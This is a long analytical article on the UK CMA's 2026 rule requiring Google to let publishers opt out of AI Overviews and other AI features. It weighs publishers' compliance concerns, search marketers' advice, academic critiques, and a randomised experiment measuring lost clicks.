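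Tim Squirrell, head of strategy at Foxglove, raised a problem that would remain even if Google started to pay. He told Digiday that if the terms of each licence stay secret, the "informational asymmetry" gives Google a real advantage. Google would know what it had paid every publisher, but each publisher would know only its own price, so a small magazine could not tell whether a similar one had been paid twice as much. A publisher with unusually good terms might prefer secrecy, but most would probably gain from knowing the going rate.

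### How publishers could check that Google complied

Merali gave Digiday a "wish list" of clear data on how AI affects visibility, guarantees that opting out would not harm a site, and "an auditable system" that would let publishers verify for themselves what was happening. Publishers were tired of Google saying, without providing data of its own, that they were measuring the effect of AI Overviews wrongly.

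The most serious accusation came from Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, whose members include more than 2,000 news brands. He told Digiday that Google "generally doesn't care" when European publishers opt out and keeps using their content, even from behind paywalls. Digiday gave no example, and Gammeltoft did not say which opt-out he meant. Google-Extended never covered AI Overviews, and many publishers let Googlebot read paywalled articles so that they rank in search. These two facts could explain some of what his members had seen. Google responded to such suspicions by saying that the CMA had never found a technical failure in its controls, and that it respects Google-Extended when a site uses it.

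Foxglove based its distrust on Google's record and attached several pages of examples. The most relevant comes from France, where press publishers had complained about how Google handled payment for their content. The French competition authority issued injunctions in April 2020 and fined Google €500 million in July 2021 for failing to comply with them. Foxglove also described how Google, when the EU required it to share search data with rivals, set thresholds that excluded over 99% of queries. Some of the document is exaggerated. For instance, it states that the EU can fine companies only for deliberate breaches of antitrust law, when negligence is enough. But the French case alone is a fair reason not to rely on Google's own account of its compliance.

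Bannister expected Google to continue to "delay and obfuscate" while claiming to cooperate and then, if the CMA imposed a firm rule, to comply in the most "ham-fisted" way possible. Google moved faster than he predicted and was testing a control by June, but publishers soon found fault with it.

The CMA had proposed one independent audit at the start, followed by reports from Google every six months. The News Media Association wanted an independent audit every six months, with the CMA choosing the auditors and Google paying. It presented this as a compromise that would burden Google much less than separate crawlers would. Foxglove wanted Google to tag content electronically to show which crawler had supplied which feature, so that publishers could change their robots.txt files and see what happened.

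Google opposed third-party testing and said that publishers could check for themselves by entering prompts related to their articles and seeing whether the articles came up. This test is weak because it can catch Google citing a page it should have left out, but can't show whether Google still uses a page without citing it or trains on it. In the same response, Google argued against page-level opt-outs partly by saying that its AI answers vary unpredictably. If they do, an article's absence from one answer is little evidence that Google has excluded it.

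Andriychuk and colleagues cared more about results than audits. They asked the CMA to set measures of success in advance and build in a formal review, because they feared "compliance formalities that leave the underlying dynamics unchanged". They also noticed a risk that others had missed. When an AI answer draws on many sources, Google decides which to credit and how prominently, so an attribution rule could in effect give it another ranking system to run.

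In June the CMA said it would rely on regular compliance reports from Google, direct oversight while Google built the controls, and its formal powers to demand evidence. It will also monitor how many and what kinds of publishers use the control.

### Google's answer to the publishers

Google maintained that training AI models doesn't harm publishers. As Digiday summarised the argument, a trained model soon goes out of date and tends to produce false information, so it can't replace publishers' pages.

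This argument is broadly right about training and today's news, but publishers complained mainly about AI Overviews, which rely on grounding. The News Media Association also disputed the argument itself. It wrote that people consult news publishers on much more than current events, and that Google may need grounding less as it fine-tunes its models more often on high-quality material. That seems plausible for a guide to pruning roses, which a model could learn once and use for years, but much less plausible for an election result.

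After several weeks of talks with publishers, Google said in its formal response of 25 February that it recognised the "potential utility" of a new control over grounding and considered it "achievable". But it called the requirements around the control "disproportionate", including page-level opt-outs, detailed attribution duties, published measures of factual accuracy and reporting every six months.

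The CMA had expected the opt-out to give Google a reason to credit sources well, and Google argued that this incentive made a separate attribution rule unnecessary. Merali and Cowen doubted that publishers could afford to opt out, and the incentive is weak if they can't.

Google also objected to a requirement to provide data on the quality of clicks from AI features. It said that publishers could already judge this from their own analytics, and that the CMA had cited only five responses in support. In the same document, Google repeated its claim that AI Overviews deliver "higher quality clicks", citing a post on its own blog. Google is in a weak position to resist publishing the figures behind this claim if it wants others to believe it.

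In its response, Google challenged the CMA's finding that Google supplies 37% of online referrals to news and press publishers. It correctly noted that the figure comes from only 13 publishers. As an alternative, it cited research by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, in which search engines, social media and other online intermediaries together account for 29% of the time people spend on news. But time spent on news is weak evidence of where a website's visitors come from. Google's fuller criticisms are in a confidential annex. The CMA chose not to gather more evidence, reasoning that benefits it had not counted would outweigh any overestimate.

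Google then argued that publishers' traffic had been falling for a decade before AI Overviews, citing the rise of social media and podcasts. It also cited a 2016 European Commission survey in which 47% of UK users who browsed news through search engines, social media or aggregators did not click through to the articles. AI Overviews could still be making the decline worse, and in Google's own randomised experiment, clicks to publishers had fallen when a summary appeared.

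On 18 March, the day the CMA published the responses, Google released a short public version of its own. It said it was now "developing" an opt-out, after saying in January that it was "exploring" one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Developing" Opt-Out of Generative AI Features in Search* (2026) called this "big news" for site owners unhappy about feeding Google's AI answers. The statement still gave no date or design and did not mention payment or separate crawlers.

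Google also softened its position on page-level controls. In its February response, it had warned that letting publishers opt single pages in and out would force it to crawl those pages repeatedly, which would burden everyone. The CMA found no evidence that page-level controls would require extra crawling. In later discussions, Google confirmed that it could build the controls and said it would need nine months.

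## Why many search marketers advised staying in

Many search marketers thought most sites would be unwise to opt out, even if Google built the control exactly as publishers wanted. The AI Overview would still appear on the results page, without the sites that had opted out.

Nick LeRoy, an independent SEO consultant, called opting out "a trap" in Search Engine Land's *Google just released an AI opt-out feature*, published in June 2026, about a week after Google announced the control. He argued that when a site opts out, "the only thing that changes is which brands are eligible to appear". If the travel site Expedia left Google's AI features, he wrote, people would still plan holidays and Google would show them another company. If the personal finance site NerdWallet left, people would still research credit cards.

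Others had said much the same before the control existed. Rahul Jain, chief executive of Noble, wrote on LinkedIn while the CMA was still considering its rule that opting out would "hurt most publishers more than it helps". According to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*, he reasoned that a site gets no protection by leaving and only removes itself from where people are looking. *How Will Control Over AI Overviews Impact Businesses?* (Storm, 2026) collected SEO consultants' reactions to the January plan. One of them, Sarah Berry, expected that if a major publisher left, another would "gladly take their spot". Dan Shaffer thought only Google would win, since it could answer any later complaint by saying the site could have opted out.

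These authors all make their living from search visibility. Noble sells services that help brands appear in AI-generated answers. Berry and Matthew Gibbons work for the agency WebFX. Gibbons wrote that most businesses should "probably not" opt out and ended his article by inviting them to hire WebFX for "AI-ready SEO". LeRoy advises companies on SEO and AI. Semrush, which sells search marketing software, owns Search Engine Land, though the site says it did not ask him to mention Semrush. A client that opts out has little use for help appearing in Google's AI answers. Still, the central claim is easy to check, because Google describes the control as removing a site from the AI features, not the features themselves.

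The case that a site gains little by leaving is stronger than the case that it loses much. The loss depends on how many people click the links in AI answers, which nobody outside Google knew in June. If those links bring almost no visits, a site loses almost nothing by leaving, and "trap" is too strong a word. LeRoy accepted that the data was incomplete but said waiting for perfect data had "never been a winning strategy". One site later tried leaving for 28 days.

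News sites that opt out may also lose visibility in Top Stories, the row of articles Google often shows for topical searches. Google now places some of these rows inside AI Overviews. NewzDash, which sells tracking data to publishers, looked at trending news results that included Top Stories and found the row inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of them in the US and 17.46% in the UK. In those cases, the row did not also appear in its usual place, so a site excluded from the AI Overview would not have appeared in Top Stories at all. NewzDash's chief executive, John Shehata, thinks opting out will probably exclude publishers from the rows inside AI Overviews. Google had not confirmed this by 1 August, when Search Engine Journal reported the figures, and NewzDash had not published its sample sizes.

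### Why each site stays when all might gain by leaving

Berry added that who wins and who loses depends partly on how many sites opt out, a qualification missing from LeRoy's article. Suppose, for example, that people ask Google the same question 10,000 times a month, and five equally good sites can answer it.

- While Google shows an AI Overview, the ordinary links get 3,000 clicks, or 600 for each site, whether or not the site has opted out.
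- The links inside the AI Overview get another 500 clicks, shared equally among the sites that have stayed in.
- If all five sites leave, Google has no good source and shows no AI Overview. The ordinary links then get 5,000 clicks, or 1,000 for each site.

| Invented example | Clicks to each site that stays | Clicks to each site that leaves | Clicks to all five sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five stay | 700 | – | 3,500 |
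| One leaves | 725 | 600 | 3,500 |
| Four leave | 1,100 | 600 | 3,500 |
| All five leave | – | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The first site to leave drops from 700 clicks to 600, and its four rivals rise to 725, because Google can write the answer from four sites as easily as from five. A second site that left would drop from 725 clicks to 600. As long as any rival stays in, a site gets more clicks by staying in too.

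If all five sites opted out, each would get 300 more clicks than at the start. But if one then opted back in, it would have the AI Overview to itself and get 1,100 clicks instead of 1,000, so the boycott would be hard to sustain. Economists call this a collective action problem.

Whether a site would gain by going back depends on how many clicks a lone source would get. If an AI Overview with one source drew only 300 clicks, the returning site would get 900 in total, less than the 1,000 it had outside. No site would then gain by returning, and the only difficulty would be getting all five to leave.

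Even that would be very hard. Most common questions have far more than five possible sources, including Wikipedia, forums, government sites and shops that want to appear in AI answers. Publishers who agreed to leave together would also have to consider competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals.

LeRoy's argument therefore holds for one site acting alone, which is the case consultants usually advise on. But sites may stay in without being content with the AI features. In the example, all five stay in, although each would get more clicks if the AI Overview did not exist. Stuart Forrest, the former Bauer executive, told Digiday he feared that hardly anyone would opt out and that Google would use this as evidence that publishers were happy with AI search.

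### Cohen and Davies's case against an opt-out rule

Spencer Cohen of the University of Oxford and Todd Davies, a doctoral student in competition law at University College London, also think that sites would gain little by leaving. In *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, published in April 2026 in the Journal of European Competition Law & Practice, they argue that an opt-out rule would be ineffective and might do harm. Unlike the marketers, they conclude that the regulator should do more.

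Regulators had focused on Google's use of publishers' work without real consent or payment. Cohen and Davies think the more serious harm from AI Overviews is that Google keeps readers on its own page when they would otherwise have visited a website. They draw on the EU's Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission found that Google could "dramatically" increase traffic to its own products by placing them at the top of its results. They admit that the precedent is not an exact fit, because Google does not rank AI Overviews among the results. They rely instead on a broader principle that a dominant company must not undermine the competitive structure of a market.

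They also argue that a competition remedy has to end the harm that justified it. They call the opt-out "a solution to the wrong problem" because it changes whose pages Google summarises, but Google still shows the summary and keeps the readers.

Cohen and Davies also deny that the rule gives publishers a worthwhile choice. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that extra options make people freer only if the options are valuable, and Cohen and Davies don't think opting out is. They call it "commercial self-sabotage", citing figures from the marketing agency Seer Interactive in which sites cited in an AI Overview had a click-through rate in ordinary results almost three times that of uncited sites. They share the News Media Association's worry that small publishers will find an opt-out hardest to use, and add that Google could design the control to discourage publishers from opting out.

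The Seer figures are weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because cited and uncited sites may differ in other ways. A famous site at the top of the results is probably more likely both to earn a citation and to attract clicks, and it would keep some of that advantage after opting out. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a given site would lose by opting out. Cohen and Davies also wrongly describe Google-Extended as an option that removes a site from Google Search altogether. This error barely affects their argument, because the tools that did keep pages out of AI Overviews at the time also harmed those pages' ordinary search listings.

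The second half of the paper lists five risks of an opt-out: poorer AI answers, credit going to the wrong publisher, free-riding by Google, political bias and harm to democracy. The bias argument is the least familiar. If outlets on one political side opt out more often than those on the other, Google's summaries will draw on a skewed set of sources. Wealthy backers who fund a publication to spread their views, and don't need it to make money, would have good reason to keep it in AI search.

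Some of these risks are serious only if many sites, or a few important ones, leave. That is hard to reconcile with the first half of the paper, which argues that publishers have almost no reason to leave.

Cohen and Davies suggest three alternatives. They prefer an opt-in system to an opt-out, but do not endorse it as a good outcome. Regulators could order Google to withdraw AI Overviews, which would be simple to supervise but require proof that nothing milder would work. Regulators could also make Google pay licence fees, which Cohen and Davies think would be fairer but inadequate alone, since readers would still not reach the publishers' sites and publishers might become dependent on Google's money. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help*, a blog post summarising the paper, Davies added that authorities should consider an interim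 measure to curtail AI Overviews.

Davies disclosed that he was a software engineer at Google from 2016 until March 2022 and has had no relationship with the company since. Cohen had nothing to disclose. Their proposals are much harsher on Google than the CMA's, so any influence Davies's old job had on the paper did not favour Google.

Cohen and Davies sent a version of the paper to the CMA's consultation before its June decision. In the decision, the CMA cited them among the respondents who thought publishers might feel unable to opt out in practice. Its reply dealt with bargaining power and fair payment, but not the claim that the main harm is the loss of readers. The CMA lists "allowing publishers to maintain the web traffic needed to monetise content" among the benefits it expects the rule to support, but Cohen and Davies think an opt-out can't deliver that.

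Will Hayter, the CMA's executive director for digital markets, also dismissed the dispute over defaults as overblown. According to Digiday, he thought Google could in principle comply with either an opt-in or an opt-out. But a company with that freedom will choose the default that keeps sites in, as Google did.

### When a rival can't take the site's place

The marketers' argument depends on Google finding another page about as good. If only one site in the invented example could answer the question, it would get 3,500 clicks by staying in and 5,000 by leaving. Leaving would help only if Google then showed no AI Overview, or one so poor that readers went on to the links.

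Cohen and Davies point out that the best answers to specialist questions often come from very few websites. They mention this as a risk to the quality of AI Overviews, but it also gives those websites a better reason to opt out than most sites have.

Exclusive reporting offers limited protection to a publisher that opts out. Cohen and Davies imagine a subscription newspaper that has opted out and then exposes an elected official's wrongdoing after a years-long investigation. Its rivals write up the story without doing their own reporting, and Google summarises and cites the rivals, so the newspaper loses both the clicks and the credit. A major scoop is probably the hardest kind of story to protect by opting out, because other outlets want to repeat it. A specialist report that no rival rewrites may be safer.

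Paid archives and databases are harder to copy. Gibbons conceded that sites with proprietary data may benefit from opting out. Suppose a company sells detailed salary figures. Newspapers can repeat its national average, but not its figures for every job in every town. If Google can read those figures and an AI answer includes one a customer would have paid for, the company loses a sale. Digiday likewise suggested that some subscription-heavy and niche outlets might experiment with opting out if protecting the value of their work mattered more than a few extra visits. Outlets that depend on advertising had much less room to experiment.

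Google's behaviour suggests that it does not regard all pages as interchangeable. The Keyword, a marketing news site, reported in June that Google's updated guidance recommends unique, "non-commodity" content as one of the main ways to appear in AI features. *Should Publishers Block Google's AI From Using Their Content?* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) reports that by October Google was also testing payments to publishers whose content "contributes significantly" to its AI answers. Google would have little reason to pay for pages it could easily replace. But one source said the early payments were small compared with advertising revenue, and the publishers could not see how Google calculated them. An executive also warned that accepting the money might weaken a publisher's position in later negotiations, because Google could say it had already paid.

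A control that covers a whole site is of limited use because few websites consist entirely of irreplaceable pages. The CMA expects publishers that can withdraw only some of their content to use page-level controls, which are due by March 2027.

### Being named without being clicked

LeRoy's advice suits shops much better than publishers that live on advertising. He described a customer who first sees a brand in an AI Overview, later finds it through ordinary search, and finally buys after arriving another way, such as through an advert. Berry compared repeated mentions in AI answers to word of mouth and said they could lead to a phone call or a sale without a click. A shop can profit from this because it earns its money from the sale, whereas an ad-funded publisher usually earns nothing until somebody opens a page.

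Suppose, again with invented figures, that Google's AI answers name a kettle shop and a news site 1,000 times each. If ten people click through to the news site, and it earns £15 per thousand page views, those visits bring in 15p. If one of the thousand people who saw the shop's name later buys a kettle there, at a profit of £20 to the shop, the mentions have brought in that £20 even if nobody clicked.

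LeRoy's two examples differ in this respect. Expedia sells travel, so it can gain when people remember its name. NerdWallet earns much of its money when readers of its site apply for a financial product, so a mention that replaces a visit is worth less to it. Subscription publishers are in between, since a familiar name may eventually help sell a subscription.

The benefit to brands is plausible, but the marketers offered little evidence of its size. Abby Fields, another consultant Storm interviewed, said many businesses had seen traffic fall while visibility and revenue rose sharply, but she gave no figures. Mentions can also do harm. Wilson-Beales reported the marketer Wil Reynolds's argument that appearing in an AI answer is worthless if the answer steers people elsewhere, as when ChatGPT told users to look beyond Airbnb. Lace Llanora, one of Storm's colleagues, cared more about letting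 businesses correct false statements in AI Overviews than about letting them opt out.

Some marketers also benefit when other people's sites stay in. Public relations agencies try to get their clients into the news partly because Google may then use the coverage in an AI answer. A specialist whom The Keyword names only as Natalie warned that if major news publishers opted out, "that pipeline shrinks". A brand can therefore lose visibility when a newspaper opts out, even though the newspaper may have earned almost nothing from the AI answer that named the brand.

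These differences may help explain why more respondents to the January poll said they would stay in than block Google. Many shops and software companies could sensibly stay in even if AI Overviews reduced their visits. If more respondents worked for such businesses than for publishers, the result would lean towards staying for reasons that don't apply to a newspaper funded by advertising. This is only an inference, because the published results don't show whom the respondents worked for. The poll also asked what each person would do, not what they wanted every site to do, so someone willing to join a general boycott could still have honestly voted "no".

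## What a field experiment found about AI summaries and clicks

The case for staying in depends on the AI Overview still appearing after a site opts out. To weigh that case, a site owner needs to know how many clicks the summary takes from websites. The CMA withheld the result of Google's own randomised experiment, but Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University ran a smaller one without Google's help. They reported their first results in April 2026 in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, which they revised in June.

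### How the experiment worked

Agarwal and Sen recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. They installed a browser extension that checked their recent history and rejected anyone who had barely used Google. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 entered the experiment. Those removed included 19 people who rated search results for Google and so might not search like ordinary users.

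The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three groups for two weeks in January and February 2026:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension deleted each summary as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

The extension recorded when Google tried to show a summary, even if the extension then hid it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search across the first two groups. Searches where Google offered no summary served as a check, because the extension changed nothing there and both groups should have clicked about equally often. Afterwards, over 95% of people in these groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

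### Clicks with and without the summary

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports in its revised main results that when a summary appeared, clicks on unpaid links to outside websites fell by 39.8% and searches without any such click rose by 34.5%. The count includes clicks on links inside the summary, so the 39.8% drop already accounts for visits the summary sent to websites.

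The April draft has a fuller breakdown, and its main averages differ from the revised ones by no more than 0.01.

| Searches in the April draft | Outside clicks per search, summaries shown | Outside clicks per search, summaries hidden | No outside click, summaries shown | No outside click, summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google tried to show a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% |
| No summary | 0.63 | 0.66 | 50% | 47% |
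| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | 60% | 50% |

The 40% fall in clicks applies only to searches with a summary, which were about 42% of the total. Across all searches, clicks fell by about 19% (from 0.64 to 0.52). Some of that fall is probably due to chance, because the group without summaries also clicked slightly more on searches where the extension had changed nothing.

Clicks on adverts did not change detectably. Most of the lost clicks would have gone to the highest-ranked websites. When a summary appeared at the top of the page, as most did, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the summary was hidden. In the revised paper, the effect was clear for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. The researchers could not detect an effect when people wanted a particular site or something to buy, but they had fewer of those searches to analyse.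 This fits the earlier contrast between the kettle shop and the news site, because a publisher of explanations is more at risk of losing clicks than a shop.

The results for AI Mode are less reliable because many people in that group dropped out or installed other extensions to avoid it. The AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the group that used Google as usual. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory. A reliable estimate would have been useful because Google's opt-out control also covers AI Mode.

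### How certain the result is

The effect on clicks is much too large to be due to chance, but 39.8% is a more precise figure than the data justify. In the April draft, people who saw summaries averaged about 16 clicks to outside websites over the two weeks from searches that triggered a summary. People whose summaries were hidden made 7.6 more, with a standard error of 2.0, which gives a 95% range of roughly 3.6 to 11.5 extra clicks. Counted per person, the summaries reduced clicks to outside websites by about a third, slightly less than the 38% reduction per search reported in the same draft.

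The evidence on how often people search is weaker. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference, but their margin of error runs from about 22 fewer searches without summaries to 12 more, on an average of 98. An experiment of this size can't rule out Google's claim that summaries make people search more.

The participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers in one country, so the results don't cover phones or British users. They also don't separate news sites from the rest of the web, and Google has changed the design of its summaries since February. In an interview with Eric Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen said the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks, among the roughly 60% of participants who kept the extension, and found consistent results.

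### No measurable loss of satisfaction

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find on a five-point scale. The average ratings were almost identical with and without summaries. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving search for users.

The survey is poor evidence that the summaries have no benefit. Agarwal told Seufert that a summary might save people a little effort each time and that they might not remember it two weeks later. The survey could detect a large change, because people sent to AI Mode rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. But most people never noticed that their summaries were gone, so they were unlikely to complain. Saving a few seconds on each search could still be worth something to them.

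### Why traffic charts can't answer the same question

A traffic chart can't show how many visits a site would have had if Google hadn't introduced summaries. People Inc., which owns PEOPLE, Allrecipes and Investopedia, had 1.61 billion visits to its 19 main sites in the third quarter of 2026, down 26% from 2.17 billion a year earlier. Rijo (2026) reports in *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* that the company mainly blamed AI search. This is one company's count of visits from every source, so it doesn't measure visits lost from Google. Tobitt (2026) reported with the first-quarter results that referrals from Google to People Inc. had fallen by 63% in two years.

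AI Overviews probably caused part of that fall. But even if every search that might have led to People Inc. had shown a summary, the average effect in the experiment would account for a loss of about 40%. Changes in Google's ranking, the growth of chatbots and shifts in what people want to read could all have contributed, and a traffic chart shows only the combined effect. One of LeRoy's examples of a site that should stay in was NerdWallet. Growtika, an SEO firm, estimated that NerdWallet's monthly search visits had fallen 73% from their peak by January 2026, but acknowledged that it couldn't prove the cause from traffic curves.

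Random assignment avoids this problem. A ranking change or a slow news week in January would have affected both groups alike, so it can't explain why one group clicked more than the other.

Researchers without an experiment can look for a comparison group instead. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages around the time AI Overviews arrived in the US. This rules out causes that affect all languages equally, but not those that affect English more, such as a chatbot that caught on first among English speakers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a fall in Wikipedia traffic of about 15%, while Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reported a fall in search referrals of about 5%. Neither figure contradicts the 40%,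 because both include visits from searches that had no summary.

### The Pew figures from 2025

Before the experiment, the best-known numbers came from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. The US research organisation analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The participants clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to a results page without a summary, and in 8% of visits to one with a summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits.

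According to PPC Land, Google dismissed the study for its "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". One reasonable objection is that Google chooses which searches get a summary, and it may choose simple questions that would have led to few clicks anyway. The difference Pew found would then come from the questions rather than the summaries.

The experiment helps show how serious this problem is. With summaries hidden, people made an average of 0.61 clicks per search where a summary would have appeared and 0.66 on other searches, so the two kinds of search were not very different. In the group that used Google as usual, a Pew-style comparison of searches with and without summaries (0.38 clicks against 0.63) gives a fall of 40%, very close to the true effect. This weakens the objection, but it doesn't confirm Pew's exact figures, since Google was showing summaries on a different mix of searches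 in 2025.

Pew's 1% figure is also less damning than it sounds, because people in its data rarely clicked on anything. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) took the figure to mean that people "almost never" click on links in summaries, but those links received roughly one in nine clicks on pages with summaries. Agarwal and Sen put the links' share at about 8% of all clicks, so the two results are closer than they look.

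### Google's "bounce clicks"

Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, accepts that AI Overviews remove some clicks but says publishers lose little of value. In April 2026 she told a Bloomberg podcast that the summaries mostly cut "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page, gets a quick fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. She said people who want to read at length still click through.

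Reid had been making a similar case since her 2025 post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, which described total clicks to websites as "relatively stable" over the year and said that good-quality clicks had increased. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* pointed out that she gave no supporting data then or in two later interviews.

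Agarwal and Sen tested the idea in their revised paper by measuring how often people pressed the back button to return to Google, how often they left a page within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed. None of these measures differed meaningfully between the groups.

If Reid were right, the bounce rate should have been much higher in the group without summaries. On the revised figures, 100 searches produced 37 outside clicks with a summary and 62 without. If 11 of the 37 clicks (about 30%) were bounces, and the 25 extra clicks were all bounces too, the group without summaries would have had 36 bounces in 62 clicks, or 58%. The experiment would probably have detected a gap that large.

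This is good evidence against the claim that the lost visits were mostly worthless, at least on desktop. It is less informative about Google's other claim, that the visitors who do arrive from AI Overviews are especially valuable. Only about 8% of clicks came from links in the summaries, too few to study closely, and the extension couldn't track whether people bought anything or subscribed. Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something different, or might have enough data to detect effects that the researchers couldn't.

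Even a real bounce can earn money for a publisher that relies on advertising, because the page may show an advert before the reader leaves.

Google could settle much of this by publishing its own experiment. The useful figures would be clicks with summaries shown and hidden, split by length of visit, whether the person went straight back to Google, and type of website. Publishers could add sales and subscriptions from their own records. The CMA wants publishers to have a narrower set of click data. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, it should include a way to identify visits from AI features, which would help to test whether those visitors are more valuable. But click counts, including those Google released in December 2026, record only visits that took place, so they can't show whether the missing visits would have been bounces.

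### Removing a summary and removing one site from it

Agarwal and Sen hid the whole AI summary, which let every site on the page regain clicks, whereas a site that opts out removes only its own content from the summary.

The same 100 searches produce 62 clicks to websites without a summary and 37 with one. About three of those 37 come through links in the summary, if the 8% share holds for these searches. A site that opts out gives up its part of those three clicks. It does not recover any of the 25 lost clicks (the 40% drop), because the summary that kept those people on Google still appears.

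The experiment comes closer to describing an opt-out in the rare case where Google can't write a decent summary without the site. Summaries send few clicks, which suggests that other sites would neither lose nor gain much traffic by opting out, though a site that Google cites unusually often could lose more. To measure the effect of opting out directly, researchers would have to remove randomly chosen sites or pages from the summaries while still showing the summaries, and one site's 28-day trial is a much weaker substitute.

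In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Agarwal and Sen view an opt-out much as Cohen and Davies do. They think publishers should have a say in how Google uses their work, but that an opt-out may not address the underlying economic problem of lost visits. They overstate the loss when they write that, whether or not it opts out, a publisher "is unlikely to receive any traffic" when a summary appears. Participants in their experiment still made 37 outside clicks per 100 such searches.

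They would prefer changes to the page itself, such as much more prominent links to sources. Payment for each citation could help in the meantime, they write, but a publisher that gets money instead of visits still loses the chance to turn readers into subscribers and learn what they like to read. They also worry that licensing would favour large publishers.

Agarwal suggested to Seufert that Google could move the summary down the page, show only a line or two of it, or let people choose whether to open it. He doubted that Google would do any of these without regulation. The experiment gives some support for moving it, since summaries lower on the page had no detectable effect on clicks. But Google chose where each summary appeared, and it may have placed them lower on searches where people were going to click anyway. Agarwal and Sen say that isolating the effect of position would require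 an experiment that varied it at random.

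## How publishers received the control Google built

On 3 June 2026 the CMA turned its January proposal into a binding rule, and on the same day Google began testing a switch that removes a site from its AI features. Trade bodies and some publishers publicly welcomed the ruling. But when Digiday asked around the industry the following week, many publishers doubted that they could risk using the switch. Some of their objections were to the CMA's rule and others were to Google's switch, and the rule and the switch differ slightly in what they cover.

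### What the CMA ordered

Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must let publishers withhold their pages from training and grounding. This applies to the AI features in search and to services outside it, such as the Gemini assistant. For grounding in search, a publisher must be able to withhold a directory or a single page. The rule keeps the January draft's duties on data and attribution, and its bans on bypassing an opt-out or penalising a site for using one.

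Google can still give publishers one combined set of figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, it should also give them an easy way to identify visits from AI features, so that they can judge the quality of those visits themselves.

| Date | What falls due |
|---|---|
| Early July 2026 | Google's written plan for complying |
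| 3 December 2026 | Everything in the rule except page-level control, so including click data |
| 3 January 2027 | First compliance report, covering June to December 2026 |
| 3 March 2027 | Page-level control |
| 3 July 2027 | Second compliance report, then one every July |
| 10 October 2030 | End of the rule, unless the CMA extends or renews Google's designation |

Google had nine months to introduce page-level control and six months to make the other changes, including those on click data. Digiday wrote that most publishers found the timeline "glacial", but it reported the deadline as nine months for all the changes.

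The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) sets out the reporting duties. Google must appoint an officer who monitors compliance and declares that each report is, as far as reasonable checks can show, complete and accurate. The reports must describe every control, how Google tested that it works (for example, by trying to defeat it), and what Google did about complaints. They must also include usage data, such as how many publishers have opted out and how many sites or pages are involved. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version, but will decide later what that must contain.

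### What changed between January and June

Publishers gained more control than the January draft had offered them, but lost some of the means of checking that Google respects it.

The publishers' biggest gain was that the final rule covers training, including fine-tuning, while the draft had covered only grounding within search. The CMA accepted their argument that Google might otherwise use fine-tuning to make up for pages it could no longer use for grounding. It also moved page-level control from the explanatory notes into the rule itself, and added that publishers must be able to use it "effectively and efficiently". A control that took a newspaper weeks to apply to its archive would presumably fail that test.

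The ban on penalising sites that opt out now has its own paragraph, partly because where the rule applies has changed. Any publisher in the world can use the controls, but the CMA can enforce them only for AI answers shown to people in the UK. That left a risk that Google would respect an opt-out in the UK but rank the site lower elsewhere. The new paragraph is meant to prevent this, and it doesn't have the geographical limit that applies to the other duties. The CMA added that a site should not lose its snippets for opting out. It accepts, as it did in January, that Google may be unable to prevent every indirect effect on ranking.

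The CMA dropped its plan for an initial independent audit, deciding that Google's own plan and reports would be enough. It can still commission an outside review if it has concerns. It also dropped its request for figures on how accurate AI answers are, because it thought publishing them would put Google at a disadvantage to rivals that publish none. Google only has to explain how it measures accuracy.

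The attribution rule became a little clearer and, in one respect, weaker. Google no longer has to provide a route to every page that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, a phrase the CMA now considers too ambiguous. Instead, it must take reasonable steps to credit the content it uses and give readers a clear way to reach it. Several advertising technology executives told Digiday they liked this part of the rule. But Chris Dicker, chief executive of the publisher Candr Media Group, thought a link inside or beneath a 500-word AI answer was worth far less than one attached to a short snippet, because the answer effectively replaces the article.

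In a provision of the notes that received little attention, the CMA says that Google may promote the benefits of staying in and may negotiate with a publisher over its use of the controls. Google can therefore offer a publisher money not to opt out. Publishers arguably wanted the control so that they could get such offers, but Google can also pay only the few sites it would miss most and ignore the rest.

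### How a site opts out

The control is in Search Console, under Settings, on a page headed "Search generative AI". According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, the help page for the switch, a site owner can choose from three settings:

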